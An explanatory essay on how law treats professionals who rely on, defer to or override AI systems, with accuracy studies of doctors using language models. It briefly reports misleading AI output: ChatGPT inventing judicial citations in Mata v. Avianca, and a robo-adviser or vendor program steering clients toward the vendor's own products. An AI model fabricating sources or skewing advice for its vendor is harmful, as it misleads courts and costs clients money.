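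### Trustees who delegate

A trustee manages property for other people, such as a widow who needs an income for life and the children who will inherit what remains. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most American states have adopted, requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would, using reasonable care, skill and caution. A court judges the portfolio as a whole, based on what the trustee could have known at the time rather than how the investments turned out. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a breach, so a trustee has less room for error than a Delaware director.

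The act lets a trustee delegate investment decisions if a prudent trustee with similar skills could properly do so. She must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the agent's work from time to time. If she does, she is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, so the widow can sue the agent if it breaches that duty.

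A program can't owe anyone a duty. If the trustee hires a robo-adviser, the firm is the agent, and the act applies much as it would to a human manager. But if she buys software and runs it herself, she probably hasn't legally delegated anything. She remains responsible for every investment, even if she accepts all the recommendations without thinking and has in practice handed over the decision.

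Setting the program's goals may matter more than picking the most accurate program. Suppose the trust holds $2 million and the widow needs $80,000 a year. A program designed to maximize growth over 30 years might put nearly everything into shares, and a crash in the second year could force the trustee to sell at low prices to pay her. Even if the program's forecasts were better than any human's, its portfolio would be wrong for this trust. A trustee with no talent for forecasting can see this if she knows what the program is designed to maximize.

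Cost matters too, because the act allows only appropriate and reasonable expenses. If a human manager charges 1 percent a year and a program charges 0.25 percent, the program saves this trust $15,000 a year. If the two perform equally well, the lower cost would favor the program, as with Meehl's formulas.

A trustee will find it hard to tell whether a program beats the market or only matches it. Suppose it beats the market by two percentage points a year on average, but its result in a typical year is about six points above or below that average. She would need about 36 years of results to show, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that its lead was not luck. Few trustees can wait that long, and the vendor will have replaced the model many times by then. When she reviews the program, she can learn more from whether it followed her terms, what it cost and whether the vendor has changed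 it than from its returns.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). The opinion does not bind state courts, but most states base their rules on the association's model. Under the duty of competence, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, though she need not be a technical expert. She must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. Under the duty of supervision, managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, train their staff and make sure everyone, including outside providers, complies.

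Courts punish lawyers who file AI output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented and, as Mojica recounts, stood by them even after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, but noted that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not improper. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that a prominent Delaware firm also submitted a filing with AI errors. In 2026 it apologized to the state's business court and asked the court not to impose sanctions.

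These lawyers could easily have found the errors, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute. Checking is harder when the tool is more accurate than the lawyer, as document-review software often is. For such work, the ethics committee lets lawyers test the tool on a sample. A lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts can compare the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts. If those summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the remaining contracts.

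The size of the sample matters. Even if she finds no errors in 200 contracts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 75 faulty summaries in a set of 5,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a mistake would harm the client and whether human readers would make fewer mistakes.

Her own reading may also be wrong. Suppose the tool is wrong on 2 percent of contracts and she is wrong on 5 percent, but never on the same contract. Their readings will differ on 14 of the 200 contracts, and hers will be wrong on ten of those. If she counts every difference as the tool's error, she will estimate its error rate at 7 percent and may reject a tool that is more accurate than she is. She needs to reread the contract each time they differ, or ask a colleague to do so.

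### What can a fiduciary check when the machine is the better analyst?

Redoing the machine's analysis is often a poor check, because a fiduciary who is less accurate than the machine will mostly introduce errors. She can still check whether the analysis fits the decision she has to make.

Suppose a company receives an offer of $55 a share, and an AI system estimates that its shares are worth between $50 and $60. A director who could not value a company herself can still ask whether the system estimated what a buyer would pay for the whole company or what a single share would sell for on the market, and how close its earlier estimates came to the prices in real sales. She might also know something that is missing from the system's data, such as a large contract the company expects to win next month. She doesn't need to be better at valuation than the system to ask such questions. Trans Union's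 directors failed to ask questions of this kind.

If the answers give the director no reason to depart from the machine's estimate, following it is reasonable. Requiring her to form an independent valuation first would probably make the board's decisions worse. The law can fairly require her to show why she trusted the system for this question, and it should require the same when she trusts an investment bank.

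A fiduciary, like a doctor, could be accused of breaching her duty of care by *not* using a machine that outperforms human analysts. A Delaware director breaches that duty only if she is grossly negligent, and even then her company's charter will usually excuse her from paying damages. Trustees and lawyers are liable for ordinary negligence, so they are likely to face such claims first. The bar association's committee thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently.

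Someone would first have to show that the machine is better at the task. The 36-year calculation suggests that this is rarely possible for picking investments, and a trustee is hardly careless for ignoring an advantage that nobody can demonstrate. Narrower tasks are different. If cheap software reliably detects forged invoices, an adviser or trustee who pays forged invoices because she never installed it may struggle to defend herself.

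### Whose interests does the system serve?

A system can make accurate forecasts and still steer customers toward whatever its vendor sells. Suppose a program correctly predicts that ten funds will each earn 6 percent a year before fees, then recommends the vendor's own fund, which charges 0.3 percentage points a year more than the others. If the others charge nothing, an investor who puts $500,000 into one of them would have about $1.60 million after 20 years. In the vendor's fund, she would have about $88,000 less. Validating the forecasts would not reveal the problem, because every forecast was right.

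In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle an SEC case over a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. The robo-adviser kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, and Schwab had not told them. The companies did not admit or deny the findings.

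A fiduciary can test for such bias by giving the program two funds that are identical except that the vendor owns one, then swapping the labels to see whether the recommendation follows the vendor's name. She can also ask how the vendor makes money. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers' general duty of loyalty still applies.

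Employees, as well as vendors, might manipulate a system for their own benefit. In September 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee, with secretly manipulating the firm's investment models to earn millions of dollars in extra pay. Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) notes that he was a fugitive at the time. If a firm tests its models only once and employees then alter them without its knowledge, the measured error rates may not apply to the models in use.

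Goodwin points out that AI can make directors less dependent on management, because they can search the company's documents themselves. But if managers choose the tool and write its instructions, they can tell it to summarize "progress and achievements" in the board papers and leave out failures that appear only deep in the full text. The summary may then mislead directors even if every sentence is accurate. To get the benefit Goodwin describes, directors should control the instructions, or at least be able to see them.

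Loyalty also includes keeping secrets, which some AI tools make difficult. In February 2026 a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool, without his lawyer's direction, were not privileged. The tool was not a lawyer, and its terms warned that the company might share users' data with others. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court in Michigan protected the AI queries of a woman who was representing herself. Goodwin attributes the difference to the type of protection. Showing a document to any outsider can destroy lawyer-client privilege, but material prepared for a lawsuit generally loses protection only if it reaches the opponent. A director who pastes a lawyer's advice about a merger into a public chatbot may therefore give the company's opponents the right to read it.

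## Which decisions does the law reserve for a human, and which has it given to machines?

A company director may follow a machine's valuation if she can show why she trusted it. Some laws forbid a judge to let a machine decide a sentence, however accurate its predictions are. Other laws let a machine decide without human review, and aviation rules require trained pilots to follow a machine's instructions. The machine's accuracy only partly explains these differences.

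### Risk scores at sentencing

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores.

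Loomis objected that the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, that the scores described people like him rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record for mistakes. That is a weak safeguard, because a defendant who can correct the number of his arrests still can't tell whether the program gives arrests too much weight. The court also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge both.

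The court nevertheless restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest they overrate the risk from minority offenders, that nobody has validated them for Wisconsin, and that COMPAS was not built for sentencing.

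These limits are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is surely a decision about whether someone goes to prison. There is no reason to include a score in the report unless it can change the outcome of a close case, and when it does, it has determined that case. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this, although almost any judge could say the same and sincerely believe it.

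The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study called it reliable and gave its general scale a score of 0.70, which means the program would rank a randomly chosen reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Florida found that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white ones, though Northpointe disputed this.

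Better studies could make some of the court's warnings unnecessary, and the court expected judges to drop or revise them as evidence came in. One objection would remain whatever the studies found, because sentences are meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent the offender's next crime. Suppose two men commit identical burglaries, and a perfect program predicts that only one will commit another. That is a good reason to supervise him more closely, but it doesn't show that he deserves a longer sentence for the first burglary.

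### China's rule for judges

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, states in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference and may stop using it at any time, and whoever makes the decision remains accountable for it.

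The same document calls for AI almost everywhere else in the courts, including systems that recommend laws and similar cases, draft documents, separate simple cases from complex ones, and warn when a judgment departs from the usual standards. These warnings could undermine judges' independence. If a judge rejects the result the system draws from similar cases, her judgment may trigger a warning, and she may find it easier to agree. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, and that training for people who use it is neither mandatory nor systematic. Judges' independence in practice therefore depends largely on how court managers use the warnings.

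### When a credit score is the decision

European law reserves decisions for humans outside the courts too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

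A company could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it described its method only in broad terms, called the details a trade secret, and said the lenders made the decisions.

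The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant, OQ, could not demand an explanation from the credit agency, SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court in effect treated a loan officer who always adopts the score as leaving the decision to the agency that produced it.

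The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions may apply. It also doesn't specify how closely a lender must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on the German court's factual finding about refusals. A bank that lent to one in five applicants with low scores might therefore argue that its staff made the decisions, even if they had picked the successful applicants at random. The test in British data protection law is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement". That test is closer to what matters, but a regulator would find it harder to apply than a count of refusals.

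The Wisconsin court and the CJEU both considered how much the machine influenced the decision, not whether it predicted better than the person using it. A judge or loan officer can therefore satisfy the law by departing from a score more often, even when most of those departures are mistakes.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would set out when automated decisions are allowed instead of granting a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A customer can currently argue that a bank with loan officers has no need to let a machine decide, but the proposal would remove that argument. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission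 with conditions.

The change is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on their position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Article 14 and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not say which decisions a person must make. High-risk systems include programs that score people's credit or help judges apply the law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for faults, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of *automation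 bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The article guarantees that a person can override the system, but it doesn't require that person to judge well when to do so. It comes closer to requiring good judgment for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. If each reviewer would accept 10 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 1 percent would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because face-recognition programs pick out people who look alike, and a strong resemblance is likely to fool both reviewers.

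Police and border authorities can skip the two-person check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. But their mistakes can put people in jail. Police in St. Louis, for example, jailed someone after relying on a wrong face-recognition match.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now has the duties starting on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many diagnostic systems fall into the second group because they are medical devices.

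### Clinicians, therapists and engineers

Some American states reserve certain professional decisions for license holders. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve claims.

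The requirement to consider the patient's history gives this rule its force. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a law that required only a doctor's signature would still allow such a process.

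Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids AI to communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, to help record and transcribe sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

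The case for the Illinois law depends partly on what clients would otherwise get. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used it improved much more than people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it gives no reason to replace therapists with chatbots. But for the many people who can't find or afford a therapist, the waiting list is the more realistic comparison. The law protects these people from bad chatbots, but it also keeps them from using good ones.

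Under an older rule in engineering, a licensed engineer may seal a design only if she prepared it or was in *responsible charge* of the work, meaning she directly controlled and personally supervised it. The public can tell from the seal who is answerable for the design.

The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows why the rule matters. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed using two shorter sets, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could bear the load. Missouri revoked the licenses of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings and who remained responsible for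 the work even if he delegated it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

Engineers have long used software for calculations that would take months by hand, so responsible charge can't mean redoing the calculations. An engineer can still check which loads the program assumed and whether the answer is plausible. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft plans, gave them only a cursory review, and didn't notice that some dimensions were wrong and safety features were missing. The board faulted the engineer for failing to stay in responsible charge but did not object to the use of AI.

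### Machines that may decide alone

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the program produces either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test the patient again in a year.

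In the trial behind the authorization, at ten primary care sites, the program detected 87.2 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. If it screened 1,000 similar patients, about 240 would have more than mild disease. The program would refer about 209 of them, along with about 71 people who didn't have it. A specialist would identify the false alarms. The 31 patients it missed would go home, and perhaps nobody would examine their eyes for another year.

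Under targets set before the trial, the program had to detect disease in 85 percent of the patients who had it and clear 82.5 percent of those who didn't. It did not have to beat eye specialists. For many patients that would have been the wrong standard, because they never see a specialist and so can't benefit from one who is more accurate. In a separate 2024 trial, 164 young people with diabetes were either offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic or referred to a specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, but only 22 percent of the second group did.

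Utah gave a machine authority over treatment as well. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The program checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded opioids and stimulants for attention disorders. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the program worked alone. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the program.

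As with the lawyer's sample of contracts, even if none of 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 120 in every 10,000. Whether that rate would be acceptable depends on how often busy doctors renew a drug they should have stopped, and on how many patients become ill because they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

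These rules send different results to a person:

| | What the machine may settle alone | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance in California | Approving care | Denying, delaying or reducing care as medically unnecessary |
| Diabetic eye screening | Clearing a patient for a year | Confirming suspected disease |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Renewing a listed drug | Doubtful cases and excluded drugs |

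California reserves for a human the decision most likely to hurt the patient, a denial of coverage. A wrong approval usually costs only the insurer money, so the insurer has good reason to look for those errors itself. In eye screening and prescription renewals, the machine makes the decision that is more dangerous when wrong, which is to report no disease or to renew a drug. The FDA and Utah accepted this because requiring a person to check every result would have removed most of the benefit.

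### Pilots who must obey the machine

Most airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If two aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their plane's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, and the DHL plane's TCAS issued a command to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

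The controller did not know what the machines had advised. The Russian crew's manuals gave them reason to trust him, and international rules were unclear about which instruction took priority. In October 2002 German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, and the following year the International Civil Aviation Organization made its rules explicit. A pilot must follow the system's order to climb or descend even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the order, the controller must stop directing the aircraft until the danger has passed.

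This rule leaves much less room for judgment than the medical ones, and the machine's accuracy is only part of the reason. The two aircraft's machines plan their maneuvers together, so a pilot who overrides one can make the other crew's correct response fatal, whereas a radiologist's override affects one patient and can be justified by a good reason. Even if controllers were right slightly more often than TCAS, it would be dangerous for one crew to obey the controller while the other obeyed the machine. Pilots also have no time to discuss the matter, since the Russian crew had little more than half a minute between the order to climb and the collision.

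Pilots can't safely rely on their own eyes either, because a crew that sees lights and decides the other plane is no threat may be looking at a different plane. The exception for danger to the aircraft is narrower and more useful. If a climb would cause a stall, the crew's other instruments can show it, and the collision system may not have accounted for it.

### Which reasons survive a more accurate machine?

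Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a law requiring a human should specify that person's role. The role could be to correct errors, take responsibility, protect the dignity of the people affected, make the decision legitimate or keep the service running when the machine fails. Each role needs different skills and powers. They warn that a person and a machine together won't necessarily have the strengths of both, and that combining them can introduce new kinds of error.

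Of the reasons to reserve a decision for a human, accuracy is the one a better machine weakens most. When software reads eye photographs better than a clinic's staff, requiring the staff to approve every result helps only if they can recognize the software's mistakes. But a decision can be accurate only if it has a right answer. A later examination can show whether a patient had retinopathy, while nobody can check in the same way whether six years was the right sentence for a burglary, so no error rate can show that a machine chooses sentences better than a judge. A machine can be better at predicting reoffending, which is only part of the judge's task.

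Accountability doesn't always require a person to decide each case. An injured patient needs someone to sue who can pay, and Doctronic's insurance may serve her better than a nurse told to approve every renewal. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that nurse's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Responsible charge avoids this by giving the engineer control as well as blame. California's law does something similar for an insurer's doctors, if the insurer gives them enough time.

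American judges generally can't be sued for damages over their rulings. They are held accountable instead through published reasons, appeals and, in states such as Wisconsin, elections, none of which a company's insurance could replace.

The argument from dignity does not depend on error rates. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that Article 22 protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Yet a loan applicant gains little dignity from an officer who just reads out her score and refuses the loan. She may want someone who will listen to her and can change the result.

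Protecting dignity by having people decide every case can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and its software misjudges 5 percent of them while its staff would misjudge 8 percent. Having staff decide every application would add 300 wrong decisions, some of them affecting people who would have been happy with the software. Letting the software decide first, and giving anyone it refuses a proper hearing, would protect dignity with far fewer added errors. Article 22 already works roughly this way where a contract or consent permits automation. Dignity also seems to matter more in some decisions than in others. Few patients would feel degraded if software examined a photograph of their retina, but many defendants would if software decided how much punishment they deserved.

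Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide, and accuracy alone can't confer it. A stranger who predicts reoffending better than a judge still has no authority to sentence anyone. But a legislature or regulator can give some authority to a machine, as the FDA and Utah did, and Article 22 allows this through its exception for decisions authorized by law. The argument from legitimacy is strongest against machine judges. Wisconsin law requires a sentence to rest on explained reasoning, which an appeals court can examine. An opaque program can't supply that reasoning, and a judge who adopted its answer and wrote the reasons afterwards would be giving the appeals court reasons that didn't produce the sentence. A future system might give the reasons that did produce its answer, which would weaken the objection, but China's rule would still exclude such a system.

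Resilience means being able to cope when something breaks. At Überlingen the backup was a machine, TCAS, which still worked when one controller was covering two workstations, technicians had switched off the main telephone lines, and the radar's visual collision warning was out of service. People can also back up machines, if they can still do the job when the machine stops. Pilots train for that in simulators, but a loan officer who has approved a machine's scores for ten years may have forgotten how to assess an applicant.

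A service may need less human backup if its work can be delayed. If the eye-screening program fails, the clinic can rebook its patients or send the photographs to specialists elsewhere. Article 14's stop button suits such a service well because the service can halt safely. Two aircraft about to collide can't stop, so their crews need to have practiced what to do if the system fails.

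## Does a human who can overrule the machine improve the result?

Laws such as Article 14 give a person the power to override a machine because legislators expect that person to catch its mistakes. Researchers can test this by comparing people working alone, people working with the machine, and the machine working alone. When the machine does better than people on average, people who use it usually do better than people who don't, but seldom better than the machine alone.

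### Doctors working with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases based on real patients. The doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then read the model's opinion and its summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

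Doctors averaged 75 percent without the model, 82 percent when they consulted it second and 85 percent when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The paper's results section reports 87 percent for the model alone, and its abstract reports 90 percent. Either figure is based on only 30 answers, so the trial can't show whether the doctors made the model's answers slightly worse or left them about as good, but it gives no sign that they improved them.

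In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring method, doctors gained much less from using a model. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors either GPT-4 and ordinary references or the references alone. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Access to GPT-4 therefore closed 2 points of the 18-point gap between the doctors and the model. In the later trial, doctors closed 7 to 10 points of a gap of 12 to 15.

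The most likely reason is how doctors used the model. In the first trial, they could question it however they liked, and many may not have known how to do it well. In the second, the researchers showed every doctor how to paste in the whole case.

In the second-opinion arrangement, the researchers told the model to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A machine that has seen the doctor's opinion is a poorer check on it, because it may repeat her mistake. Mock jurors blamed a radiologist less if she had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, but going first did not make the doctors in this trial more accurate. They scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than the doctors who saw the model's opinion first.

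Other trials have found gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher. A trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan found average scores of 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers ran it. *Augmentation or erosion?* is too pessimistic in light of the later trials. It concludes that AI has not improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but it counts only the 2024 trial as evidence.

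*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer, with passages it had found in guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

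The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. The doctors' final answers were right in 608, so they would have done better by accepting all of CORA's answers. In 219 cases, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The doctors rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these cases and were right in 31, or about a third. Overruling CORA in these cases would have improved the overall result only if the doctors had been right more than half the time.

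| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the machine, but to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better.

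The newer medical trials show that a better way of working with the machine can bring doctors much closer to its performance, but they have not shown doctors surpassing it. *AI Consilium* (October 2026), a study of AI second opinions, reviews the two trials by Goh's group and the one by Everett and colleagues, and reports that doctors with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in any of them.

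### When the machine's advice is wrong

A doctor who accepts most of a good machine's advice will score well even if she never notices its errors. Researchers therefore measure automation bias by planting errors in the advice and seeing who follows it anyway.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors assigned the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9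 percent for the others, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or more than 20 points. But no hospital would knowingly use a system that is wrong half the time. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors using such a poor system would do worse than doctors using none. It does show that a course on AI's weaknesses is not enough to make doctors catch its mistakes.

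Citations may make the mistakes harder to catch. In 48 cases in the dermatology study, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so a doctor who was already changing her mind may have read them more generously. Citations also had a benefit. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, she adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if she thought a citation supported it and 34 percent of the time if she didn't.

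Explanations have not helped much either. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, deliberately biased AI advice cut clinicians' accuracy from 73 percent to 61.7 percent. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy was 63.9 percent when the AI also showed which parts of the image it had relied on, a difference that could be chance. Berz would oblige a doctor to follow only outputs that she can understand in clinical terms. That condition protects patients only if understanding an output helps a doctor recognize a bad one, and the explanations in this experiment barely helped.

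Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

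Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the assessments. This result doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

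### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on this question, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's history, which the AI did not have. Because most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, the researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

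The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's history improved their accuracy by 4 percent. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they failed to combine it effectively with the AI's estimates.

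The gains and losses cancel out on average. The AI's estimates helped when they indicated with high confidence that the patient did not have the disease, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that the disease was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent. If the AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, its prediction adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 25 percent. If she counts it as new evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 50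 percent.

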